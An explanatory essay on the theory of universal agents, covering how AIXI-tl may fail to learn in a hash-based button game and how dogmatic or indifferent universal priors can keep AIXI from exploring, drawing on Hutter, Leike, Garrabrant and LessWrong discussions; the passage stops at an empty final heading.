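# How AIXI-tl can fail to learn, and what bad universal priors show about universal agents

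## AIXI, AIXI-tl and the claims made for them

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts out knowing only that some computable rule governs its surroundings. It considers every such rule, gives simpler rules more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do that calculation, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, a computable agent that restricts itself to programs of length l and running time t.

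itaibn0 (2014), in *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a post of 27 January on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a game with two buttons, one of which pays a dollar every time. According to the post, AIXI would learn to press the paying button, while AIXI-tl might go on pressing the other one however many rounds it played, because in each round it needs a fact that it cannot prove. The argument is informal. The half about AIXI rests on intuition, as itaibn0 admits, and the half about AIXI-tl says only that the agent "may" keep preferring the wrong button.

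Stuart Armstrong sometimes gets the credit for this game, but he wrote a different post, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, published on the same site on 10 August 2015. LessWrong's *AIXI* topic page lists both posts with their authors and dates. Armstrong's post discusses a result by Jan Leike and Hutter about AIXI itself. The failure there has a different cause. AIXI starts with a badly chosen belief and never tries the actions that would correct it.

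### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the actions so far. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and discounts them, so that later rewards count for less. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

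If the agent knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation: work through the possible futures, average over what the environment might do and maximise over what the agent might do. AIXI does not know its environment, so it puts a weighted sum of all candidates in its place:

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

Here ν runs over every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and w(ν) is the weight of ν before any evidence. Any assignment of weights counts as a universal prior if every weight is positive and the total is at most 1. The usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, so each extra bit halves the weight. The sum ξ is the universal mixture, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value under ξ. If two actions tie, the definition allows either.

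An example with only two hypotheses shows how evidence shifts the weights. Under the first hypothesis, whose shortest program has 10 bits, a left-hand button always gives a reward. Under the second, whose shortest program has 7 bits, the button gives a reward with probability 1/2. The starting weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−7), so the second hypothesis begins with 8 times the weight of the first. Each reward halves the weight of the second hypothesis and leaves that of the first unchanged. The weights are equal after three rewards, and after six the first hypothesis has 8 times the weight of the second. The mixture's probability of a reward on the next press rises from 5/9 at the start to 3/4 after three rewards and 17/18 after six. A single press without a reward would permanently eliminate the first hypothesis.

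If there is also a right-hand button that the agent has never pressed, the reliable hypothesis splits into two versions that differ only in what this button does. If one version takes 10 bits and the other 12, the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. The odds stay at 4 to 1 however many times the agent presses the left button, because both versions give the same probability to everything it sees.

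### What a change of programming language costs

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the universal Turing machine, and the definition of AIXI doesn't specify which one to use. The choice matters little for a system that only predicts.

Suppose a program generates an infinite sequence x of zeros and ones, and the predictor always guesses whichever symbol the mixture makes more probable. Each time the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so after n wrong guesses its probability for the sequence so far is at most 2^(−n). But the shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to that probability however long the sequence gets, because its output always matches the sequence. The predictor therefore makes at most K(x) wrong guesses.

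By the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, switching languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, since a program in one language will run in the other if it is preceded by an interpreter of fixed length. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the bound on the number of errors grows by at most 500 over the whole infinite sequence. The constant can still be a problem in practice. As Leike and Hutter point out, if the shortest program for x is longer than m bits, the bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

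No such guarantee is known for an agent that acts, and Leike and Hutter conclude from their theorems that there can be none for AIXI. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took. AIXI learns to predict those consequences correctly, but in general it does not learn the value of actions it hasn't tried. In the two-button example, a different language could reverse the 4 to 1 ratio, and pressing the left button any number of times would not reveal which ratio was better. Armstrong made the same distinction in the comments on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, saying that choosing a prior by complexity solves the problem of priors for passive agents but leaves it open for active ones.

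In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) wrote that no active agent can have error bounds like those for prediction, and set weaker standards. The paper's central statement about AIXI, labelled a "claim", is "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". Hutter supports it with, among other things, a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and an ordering of policies by intelligence. In that ordering, one policy ranks at least as high as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every history. AIXI comes first by construction because it maximises this expected reward. The model has kept its standing since then, and the publisher's description of the textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

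### AIXI-tl step by step

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep only short, fast environments in the mixture and search all futures as before. Hutter called the result practically useless. In chess, the agent would be better than any player that relies on exhaustive search within time t, but those players are very poor at any reasonable t.

AIXI-tl searches through policies instead. Its candidates are programs that read the history and, in each cycle, output an action and a number w, which estimates the reward the program would earn under ξ if it stayed in control from then on. AIXI-tl follows the program with the highest w, so a program with inflated estimates would always be chosen. Hutter therefore admits only programs with a proof that w never exceeds the true value, in any cycle and after any history. A program without a good estimate can output 0, which trivially satisfies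 the condition.

With a third limit, L, on the length of proofs, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Before the first cycle, generate every binary string of length L and check whether it encodes a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overestimates its value. Keep the programs for which it does.
2. Discard those longer than l bits.
3. Stop any remaining program that takes more than t steps in a cycle, and for that cycle set its estimate to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
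4. In each cycle, run all the programs on the history and take the action that comes with the highest estimate.
5. Receive the observation and reward, add them to the history and start the next cycle.

AIXI-tl searches for proofs only once, so each proof has to cover all histories in advance. But a program can contain its own checking routine, which tries to justify a bound for the current history and outputs 0 if it fails. Such a program is easy to prove valid, and how high its estimate is depends on what it can establish about that history within t steps.

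There are on the order of 2^l programs of length up to l, and each may run for t steps, so each cycle takes time of order t·2^l. At l = 100, 2^l is already about 10^30. The search for proofs runs only once, but it adds time of order L²·2^L. Since L is typically much larger than l, the search takes longer than any reasonable number of cycles, and Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the time bound.

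The optimality theorem states that AIXI-tl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of length at most L that it never overestimates. By definition, this means that AIXI-tl's estimate w is at least as high as p's in every cycle and after every history. The theorem follows immediately, because AIXI-tl always adopts the highest estimate that any of these programs gives.

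The theorem therefore compares provable estimates, which can differ from the rewards that programs earn. Suppose that three admissible programs would earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 from here on, while their estimates are 0, 0.55 and 0.5. AIXI-tl follows the second program because it has the highest estimate, as the theorem requires. The first program would earn 50% more, but AIXI-tl doesn't use it because it has no provable estimate above 0.

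Another problem is that a program's estimate is sound only if that program stays in control. If a program estimates 0.5 but runs out of time in the next cycle, AIXI-tl may hand control to one whose best estimate is 0.1, and the agent doesn't get the 0.5. Hutter discusses a form of this problem and compares it to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

Hutter also stated the limitation that itaibn0's game depends on. AIXI-tl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high value estimates. A program might choose good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them, or it might be valid but have no proof of validity of length L. Hutter doubted that finding a good action and justifying it could be completely separate problems beyond a certain level of complexity, but granted that the justification might not give a usable bound on value.

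Hutter illustrated the difference between the two agents with RSA encryption. AIXI needs very little data to read an RSA-encrypted message, because a short program can decrypt it by factoring the public key and then applying the standard formula. The factoring takes enormously long, but AIXI has unlimited computation. Hutter wrote that no practical amount of preparation time would be enough for AIXI-tl to find the factors. The 2014 game uses a cryptographic hash instead of RSA, and its reward does not depend on breaking the hash.

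### In what sense AIXI-tl approximates AIXI

A commenter on Armstrong's post said that computable versions can approximate AIXI almost arbitrarily well. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how far that is true, using limit computability as the standard. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges on the right answer. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but without knowing how close that guess is. Leike and Hutter hold that any model of an ideal agent should meet this standard, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

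AIXI is not computable outright, whatever the programming language. Suppose a program computed its policy. A second program could then simulate the first and define an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever after it first acts differently. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect zero reward from following its policy, until its expected reward fell below w, the environment's weight in its prior. But departing from the policy would have an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI would have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

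Part of the argument applies to AIXI-tl, which is a program. For every setting of its limits, some computable environment never gives AIXI-tl any reward but would reward any agent that departed from its choices. AIXI-tl must therefore fail in some environments. itaibn0's game is interesting because nobody designed it around the agent's choices, and because a person would find it easy.

Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI is not even limit computable, and they give two reasons. First, a program that approximates two values ever more closely will eventually find which is larger if they differ, but it can never confirm that they are equal. Second, Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite future counts rewards only in histories that never end, and many environments in the mixture have some probability of ending. Given a choice between a reward of 1 after which the world ends and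 a tiny reward after which it continues forever with no further reward, an agent using this definition takes the tiny reward.

Two changes remove both obstacles. AIXI becomes limit computable if value counts all rewards received, whether or not the world goes on, and if the agent may settle for a policy whose value is within some small ε of the best. The ε can shrink towards zero over time. The proof that AIXI is not limit computable applies to the original definition and uses a universal Turing machine built for the purpose. For the revised definition, the proved lower bound is weaker. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use the revised definition throughout and call it arguably the correct one.

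So it is reasonable to speak of approximating AIXI, provided that the target is a near-optimal version. This does not settle whether AIXI-tl is such an approximation. Hutter showed that, for any given history, there are provably valid programs whose estimates rise towards the best achievable value as the programs get more time. He therefore expected the behaviour of AIXI-tl to converge to that of AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grow, but he offered no theorem showing this.

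Even if the expectation is right, it concerns a fixed history and growing computing power, whereas an agent learning a game has fixed computing power and a growing history. Hutter noted that the convergence is not uniform across cycles, so a time limit that gives good estimates in cycle ten may give poor ones in cycle ten thousand. These results don't imply that AIXI-tl, with fixed limits, gets closer to AIXI by playing longer.

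## A thought experiment: the hash game

In each round of the game from *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses button 0 or button 1. The game then reveals a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 hash is h, and pays a dollar if the agent pressed 1. SHA-512 is a standard cryptographic hash function that turns any input into 512 bits almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output. Neither string affects the payment, so a person would soon ignore both and press 1 every time.

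There are 2^256 possible values of s, or about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. There are 2^512 possible values of h, so a random 512-bit string has at most a one in 2^256 chance of being the hash of a 256-bit string.

### How each agent handles a new hash

itaibn0 supposes that the agent has already played many rounds and now sees h_n, the string for round n. Suppose also that it has pressed both buttons many times, since an agent that had never pressed 1 would have a different problem, a lack of exploration.

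The best explanation of the history is the hash model, in which the game picks a random s each round, shows its hash and rewards pressing button 1. This model fits the current round only if some s hashes to h_n. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it can check all 2^256 candidates and find the one that works. The hash model therefore still fits, and it predicts a reward for pressing button 1. itaibn0 expects models of this kind to dominate AIXI's beliefs, so that AIXI presses button 1 most of the time.

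One of itaibn0's reasons for occasional exceptions is mistaken. itaibn0 counts the agent's own button presses among the data that the prior compresses, which would give AIXI an incentive to press the buttons in a simple pattern. But in Hutter's definition, an environment takes the actions as inputs and produces only observations and rewards. Its program doesn't need to encode the presses, so AIXI has no such incentive. This correction slightly strengthens the case that AIXI plays well and doesn't affect the argument about AIXI-tl.

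AIXI-tl can use a value estimate only if it is provably never too high. The true value is a sum over the environments consistent with the history, so an estimate can safely include an environment's contribution only if that environment provably fits the history. Including the hash model therefore requires a proof that h_n is a hash. But the game reveals s only after the agent has pressed a button, and no realistic time limit t is long enough to search for it. So when the agent has to decide, its estimate can't include the model with the best record.

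### Why experience does not help

itaibn0 considers an obvious repair, which is to use a model in which h_n is simply a random string. The post gives no figures, but a short calculation shows what goes wrong.

Each bit a model loses against the hash model halves its weight relative to that model. The hash model gives each round a probability of 2^-256, because s is one of 2^256 equally likely strings and determines h. A model that treats every h as a random 512-bit string gives each round a probability of at most 2^-512, even if it predicts s with certainty after seeing h. It therefore loses at least 256 bits per round, and has lost at least 256,000 by the time h_1000 appears.

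A model in which the strings are hashes up to round 999 and random from round 1,000 does much better. It matches the hash model in every completed round and loses 256 bits only once, for h_1000. Specifying the number 1,000 also takes about 20 bits, 10 for the number in binary and about 10 to mark where it ends.

| Model | Bits lost when h_1000 appears | Can AIXI-tl confirm that it fits? |
|---|---|---|
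| Every h is a hash | 0 | No |
| Hashes, then random from round 1,000 | about 276 | Yes |
| Hashes, then random from round 990 | about 2,836 | Yes |
| Every h is random | 256,000 | Yes |

AIXI favours the hash model over its nearest rival in the table by about 2^276 to 1. AIXI-tl can't count the hash model, so the model that switches at round 1,000 has most of the remaining weight. But the history doesn't test this model's predictions after the switch. One version keeps the old payment rule, and another reverses it so that button 0 pays from round 1,000 onwards. Both fit the history equally well, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths in the chosen programming language. If the reversing version is 3 bits shorter, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of button 0.

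Suppose the agent then presses 0 and gets nothing. This rules out the version that reversed the rule at round 1,000. The game also reveals s, and when h_1001 appears, every model that switched at round 1,000 falls another 256 bits behind. The leading models now switch at round 1,001. They again come in two versions, with odds of 8 to 1 for button 0. The same thing happens in every later round.

A model also doesn't have to specify a particular round. For example, each h could be a hash with probability 999/1,000 and random otherwise. If h_1000 is random, this takes about 267 bits, slightly fewer than a switch at round 1,000. But AIXI-tl has never seen a round with a random h, so the history doesn't show which button is rewarded in such a round.

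A control game shows how learning normally overcomes an unhelpful language. Let h and s be unrelated noise, with button 1 still giving reward. AIXI-tl can confirm that the simplest model, "noise in every round, and button 1 gives reward", fits the history. A model that reverses the rule at round n must also specify n. Suppose the language makes the reversing model 15 bits shorter than the simplest model before adding the bits for n. At round 10, specifying n takes about 7 bits, so the reversing model is still ahead by 8. At round 1,000 it takes about 20 bits, and the simplest model leads by 32 to 1. At round 1,000,000 the lead is more than 30 million to 1. AIXI-tl cannot recover this way in the hash game, because it can never count the correct model.

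Most programming languages would not cause this problem. Reversing a rule normally takes an extra instruction, so the model that keeps the rule would be shorter and AIXI-tl would press 1. itaibn0 grants that the reversing model "seems more complicated" and suggests only that it might be shorter in the language that defines the prior. AIXI-tl would therefore probably play the game well with an ordinary language, but it can't correct a bad one by playing.

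### Does it matter whether h is a hash?

A commenter objected that AIXI-tl should succeed, because the relationship between h and s is irrelevant to the relationship between the button and the reward. The commenter added that if it failed here, it would also fail when both strings were noise. The control game answers the second point. To the first, itaibn0 replied that if a reliable test showed that the current string was not a hash, the agent would know that the game had changed and would no longer use the same strategy. According to itaibn0, AIXI-tl treats a string it can't prove to be a hash the same as one it knows is not a hash.

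That goes too far, because an estimate that AIXI-tl accepts must be sound whether or not h is a hash. Suppose the language favours reversal, so that if h is not a hash, the expected reward this round is 0.2 for button 1 and 0.8 for button 0. If h is a hash, the expected reward is nearly 1 for button 1 and nearly 0 for button 0. The highest estimates that are sound in both cases are 0.2 for button 1 and nearly 0 for button 0. An agent that knew h was not a hash would therefore press 0, while an agent that didn't know would press 1.

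However, these figures are ordinary expectations, so they are divided by the total weight of all environments that fit the history. Hutter leaves out this division when defining AIXI-tl, because it scales the value of every policy equally. Leaving it out doesn't change how policies rank by exact value, but it can change how they rank by lower bound. Without the division, the hash model can only add to the value of button 1 and takes nothing away from button 0, so a program can ignore it and still give a valid lower bound for either button. The remaining models favour button 0 by 0.8 to 0.2, so AIXI-tl presses 0, as itaibn0 predicted.

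Putting the division back would not give AIXI-tl the safe estimates of 0.2 and 0 in practice. A program would also need an upper limit on the total weight, but programs can approximate that total only from below. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that, more generally, conditioning on observations often makes it impossible to approximate the relevant quantities from below. Both buttons might then get estimates close to 0, and the choice could depend on how the agent breaks ties.

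The argument therefore suggests only that a long run of rewards from button 1 need not make AIXI-tl prefer that button. It does not show that AIXI-tl prefers button 0.

The problem also depends on the time limit. If t allowed about 2^256 hash computations per round, a program could find s before the agent pressed a button, and its estimate could include the hash model. This fits with a remark in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI-tl can be shown to converge where values can be approximated from below, depending on the strength of its proof system. But for any fixed t, a longer s brings the problem back, since each extra bit doubles the search. The argument also assumes that there is no fast way to invert the hash and no short proof that some input hashes to h. Either would let AIXI-tl avoid the problem, even if the proof didn't identify the input.

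### Learning about facts that are too costly to compute

itaibn0's diagnosis is that AIXI-tl handles logical uncertainty badly. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that computation would settle, but at too high a cost. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate it with a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The output might depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen, and then only observation can help. Or it might depend on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and then thinking for longer would be enough. Standard probability theory has no room for the second kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every logical consequence of a belief as of the belief itself. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain of every digit of π.

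Whether h_n is a hash is a logical question in this sense. A sensible player would notice that every earlier string turned out to be a hash and assume this one is too. AIXI-tl cannot treat "h_n is a hash" as probable, because its estimates have to rest on proof.

Removing the need for proof doesn't solve the problem by itself. Garrabrant's series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) gives an example in which a predictor that doesn't require proofs settles on the wrong probabilities. The predictor adapts Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI builds on, to limited computing time. To predict a late bit in the output of a slow program, it first computes some early bits. It then samples random programs, with shorter ones more likely, until it finds a fast one that gets all the early bits right, and uses that program's output for the late bit.

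The example uses a function f whose value f(n) is 0 or 1 and takes about 2^n steps to compute. With less time than that, no method can do better than treating f(n) as a coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/3. The slow program's even-numbered bits are values of f, so bit 100 is f(100). Each odd-numbered bit is 1 if exactly one of two values of f is 1. Bit 5, for example, uses f(5) and f(100). The right probability of a 1 is therefore 1/3 for an even-numbered bit and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for an odd-numbered one.

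The predictor's programs have k² steps to guess bit k. At bit 5 they have 25 steps, too few to compute f(5), which takes 32. At bit 100 they have 10,000, enough to compute f(5) and look up their guess for bit 5. If f(5) is 0, bits 5 and 100 must be equal, so a program that guesses them differently will get one wrong. Because the predictor keeps only programs that get every checked bit right, it favours programs that copy their earlier guess. Compared with a program that guesses each bit independently at the right odds, a copying program is 3 times as likely to get both bits right if they are 1, and 1.5 times as likely if they are 0.

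The same pattern recurs at every power of ten, and over time the copying programs crowd out the others. The predictor then gives these bits a probability of 4/9 if the programs copy their guess, or 5/9 if they have to reverse it because f(5), or its counterpart, is 1. The right answer is still 1/3, because a guess made without knowing f(5) contains no information about f(100). In the comments on the June post, Garrabrant said that a formal proof of the failure was not yet written up.

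*Logical Induction* describes an algorithm that can revise its probabilities without having to stay consistent with its earlier guesses. The algorithm runs a kind of stock market in mathematical statements while a slow process proves theorems one by one. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true, and its price is the algorithm's probability for that statement. The algorithm sets prices so that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call any system of prices that meets this standard a logical inductor.

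Two of their theorems bear on these examples. The first concerns a sequence of provable statements that a program can write down efficiently. The price of the nth statement on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, however long the statement's proof is. Otherwise a trader could keep buying at less than 1 − ε, wait for the proofs and collect a profit of at least ε each time. The second covers statements whose truth looks random to a reasoner with the inductor's computing time. If a fixed proportion of them are true, the inductor's probabilities approach that proportion. The probabilities for the even bits in Garrabrant's example would therefore approach 1/3, provided f stays unpredictable in this sense.

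In the hash game, the nth statement would be "some 256-bit string hashes to h_n". Every such statement can be proved by hashing the string s that produced h_n, so a logical inductor would learn to believe each one before seeing s. The theorem applies only if an efficient program generates the strings, so it would cover a game that used a pseudorandom generator but not one that used real coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that an inductor could learn from logic and from outside data, such as the bits of a webcam image, at the same time, but leave the details to later work.

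The guarantee also has a loophole. It concerns only the limit, and 2^256 is a fixed number, so an inductor could satisfy the theorem by waiting until it had time for an exhaustive search. Making the strings longer each round closes the loophole, and the theorem still applies, but it gives no useful bound on how many rounds the inductor needs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical.

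An agent that believes h is a hash may still press the wrong button. The algorithm has no way to focus on the statements that matter for a decision. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) explains that an agent can't simply maximise expected reward according to a logical inductor, because the inductor's beliefs about actions not taken may be wrong. If the agent never presses button 1, a trader can bet that pressing it would give no reward, without ever losing money. Occasional random presses would expose the error, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require them.

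Their own theory deals with actions directly. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward. To choose an action, the agent holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promised, up to its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent earns. Small regular allowances let hypotheses that have run out of wealth bid again later. AIXI-tl also follows the highest estimate, but it admits programs based on a proof, while this agent judges hypotheses by their results.

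In the hash game, the relevant hypothesis is "press 1 and promise a dollar". That promise holds every time, whether or not anyone can prove that h is a hash. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of those guarantees. The guarantee here is a dollar per round, so the agent presses 1 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The theory covers only agents that maximise the reward of the current round, which is enough for this game because a button press doesn't affect later rounds.

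## Proofs that a universal prior can stop AIXI from exploring

Unlike AIXI-tl, AIXI can always find out whether a string is a hash, but it can still keep pressing the worse button if its prior makes the other one look too dangerous to try. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold.

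### Mixing in one more environment

The proof rests on a lemma about universal mixtures. Take a universal mixture ξ whose weights a program can approximate from below, and any environment ρ in the class. Choose rational numbers q and q′, with q above 0, q′ at least 0 and a sum of at most 1. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. Every environment keeps at least q times its old weight, so no weight falls to zero, and the new weights add up to at most 1. The definition of a universal prior requires nothing else.

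The definition therefore allows any single environment ρ, however odd, to have a weight arbitrarily close to 1, such as 0.999. A predictor recovers from such a prior, but an agent might never take the action that would show ρ to be wrong.

### The dogmatic prior

Let π be any computable policy, ε a small positive number and ξ any universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that gives the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes a different action, ν pays 0 in that step and in every later one. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can approximate ξ and compute π, so ν belongs to the class. By the lemma,

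ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is a universal mixture. Its prior is called dogmatic, because it makes AIXI conform to π for fear of the punishment. The proof has three steps.

1. The weight on ν stays constant while the agent follows π. For any history h that agrees with π, ν(h) = ξ(h), so the share of ν in the mixture is ½ξ(h) / (½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1+ε).
2. Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ, because ν and ξ predict the same rewards along π.
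3. A departure from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its value under ξ′ is therefore at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε.

So whenever the value that ξ predicts for π from the history so far is more than ε, π's next action is the only optimal one. That prediction can differ from what π really earns.

The environment ν might seem peculiar because it contains a whole universal mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Leike, 2016), gives a second proof that doesn't use such an environment. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives zero reward after any departure from π. The new prior moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. An agent that follows π can't tell the two apart, so the same argument applies.

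### The hash game with a consolation prize

Suppose that button 0 in the hash game gives a reward of 0.1 and button 1 gives a reward of 1. Let π be "always press 0" and let ε be 0.01. The weight on ν is then 1/1.01, or about 0.990, and pressing button 1 is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Once AIXI has learned that button 0 gives 0.1 per round, pressing it is worth about ten times the upper bound for button 1. AIXI therefore keeps pressing 0 and gets 0.9 less reward per round than button 1 would give. The bound already assumes the best case for button 1, so AIXI would press 0 even if ξ assigned probability 1 to button 1 giving a reward of 1 forever.

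Early in the game, ξ might still put the value of π below 0.01, and AIXI might then try button 1. A single press would reduce the weight on ν to zero, because a reward of 1 after a departure is impossible under ν, and AIXI would act on ξ from then on. A small enough ε makes the chance of such a press as small as one likes, because the value of π under ξ is positive after every history and converges to 0.1 in this game.

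This bias takes only a few bits to introduce. For the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter list the length of the interpreter needed to run the original programming language on the biased one as log₂(1/ε), rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The weight of ε/2 used above would add one bit, but the weights in Leike's version would not. A 7-bit interpreter would add at most 7 to a predictor's error bound, while AIXI goes on losing 0.9 per round. Each further bit halves the expected reward at which AIXI would give up the dogma.

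It is also hard to rule out such languages by requiring short interpreters. An interpreter in the other direction only has to describe the original machine, π and ε, so it is short as well if π is simple. Leike and Hutter add that any such test needs a reference language, and choosing that language raises the same problem.

In the original game, button 0 gives no reward, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXI will keep pressing it. AIXI must press 1 at some point, whatever its universal prior. If it never did, its expected reward would fall towards 0, but the weight it gives the true game would, with probability 1, stay above some positive number. Pressing 1 from then on would have an expected reward of at least that weight.

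A different dogma would still work there. The policy "press 1 in every tenth round" earns 0.1 per round on average. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards too steeply, its value stays above 0.01 even just after a payment. AIXI could then miss nine-tenths of the money indefinitely.

Leike and Hutter give a similar example from sequence prediction, with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, and a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following it, although random guessing would earn 1/2. They note that AIXI succeeds at this task if it cares only about the next reward. The condition on π explains why. Whenever π is about to guess wrong, its expected next reward is close to 0, so AIXI has nothing to lose by departing from π. Caring only about the next reward would not help in the altered hash game, because button 0 gives a reward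 of 0.1 in every round.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction applies to an agent that gives no weight to rewards after a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two buttons and m is 1,000. In the new programming language, every program begins with a key of 1,000 bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the buttons in that step before running the rest of the program.

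All keys have the same length, so they get equal weight, and in each round half of them swap the buttons. Both buttons therefore have the same expected reward. This is true even after button 1 has given a reward in 999 rounds in a row, because the last bit of the key is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every policy is optimal under this prior, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

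This result is weaker than the one for the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent has steps to live. The interpreter takes m bits, here 1,000, and the construction fails if the agent lives for more steps than the key has bits. For a dogmatic prior, the interpreter's length depends on ε and need not grow with the agent's lifetime, provided that π stays worth more than ε.

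### What AIXI still learns

AIXI still learns to predict under a dogmatic prior. While the agent follows a policy, the value that a universal mixture assigns to that policy converges, with probability 1, to the policy's true value. In the altered hash game, AIXI correctly comes to expect 0.1 per round from button 0. But its estimate for button 1 stays below 0.01, although the true value is 1.

AIXI therefore never notices its mistake. An observer who checked only its predictions about what happened next would find nothing wrong with them.

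### Armstrong's heaven and hell

Armstrong's 2015 post illustrates the theorem with two possible environments, Heaven and Hell. In both, the agent gets a reward of ε each time it outputs 0. If it ever outputs 1, it gets the maximum reward forever in Heaven and nothing forever in Hell. Some programming languages make Hell more than 1/ε times as probable as Heaven. With such a language, outputting 1 is worth less than ε, so AIXI always outputs 0. Because both environments give the same reward for 0, AIXI never finds out which one it is in.

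A commenter objected that this was a poor example because such an agent, if built in the real world, would soon notice that outputting 0 did not bring a reward of ε and conclude that it was not in Hell. Armstrong replied that the example was meant to show an agent in Heaven acting as if it were in Hell, and agreed that the commenter's own example was more general.

That example is an agent that keeps outputting "I am stupid". Its prior gives weight ε to a standard universal prior and the rest to a hell that responds to this output exactly as the standard prior predicts, but gives zero reward forever after any other output. Because the predictions match, no ordinary observation is evidence against the hell. It is essentially the environment ν from the proof.

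The commenter also considered whether people could break the agent's habit by punishing it. In principle they could, by giving it no reward until its expected reward fell below ε. But if ε is very small, stray rewards from cosmic rays or quantum tunnelling might keep the expectation above it. If ε is one in a million, for example, a full reward once every 100,000 steps would average ten times ε.

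Others doubted that the agent was doing anything wrong, since outputting 0 is sensible for anyone who believes Hell is so likely. Armstrong replied that the belief itself was the fault, because the choice of language made Hell artificially probable. One commenter suspected that only a language designed to cause the problem would do so. Armstrong shared this suspicion but pointed out that it was not a proof.

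### Forced learning or a better prior

The commenters then disagreed about how to fix the problem. One proposed a "pure learning" phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many different outputs. The commenter said that all universal priors should lead to the same result after a long enough phase.

The commenter who had proposed the stronger example asked how anyone would know when the training phase had been long enough. A prior might favour a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun, and no training phase could safely test that. In the commenter's view, an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced, so training is unnecessary, and it may not remove the dangerous beliefs of an agent with a bad prior. Forced learning would be useful if a prior were known to become good after a certain amount of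 it, but the commenter knew of no such prior.

Leike's results partly support both positions. A Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if some other policy explores thoroughly enough for it. But that policy should hand back control when the agent's own policy is nearly optimal, and checking that would require knowing the true environment.

The theorem's construction also shows why no fixed length of training works for every universal prior. For example, ν can behave like ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punish departures from π only after that. A million forced steps then leave the weight on ν unchanged, and the rest of the proof still applies.

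The supporter of forced learning also argued that a real machine would need a learning phase even if somebody found the right prior. The machine could not compute all the prior's consequences, so its logical uncertainty would distort the beliefs it acted on. This argument connects the dispute with the hash game. It is a reason to doubt that a better prior is enough, but it doesn't answer how long to train.

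Armstrong suggested looking for a minimum rate of exploration, because it might be easier to find than a prior that leads to good exploration by itself. The critic replied that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior. If an experiment would destroy the universe under one theory of physics but be harmless under another, whether to run it depends on how probable each theory is. This objection is convincing against a fixed rate that ignores such risks, but it does not settle how to choose the prior. The dogmatic prior shows that we cannot simply use the prior defined by an arbitrary universal machine.

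### How the two failures differ

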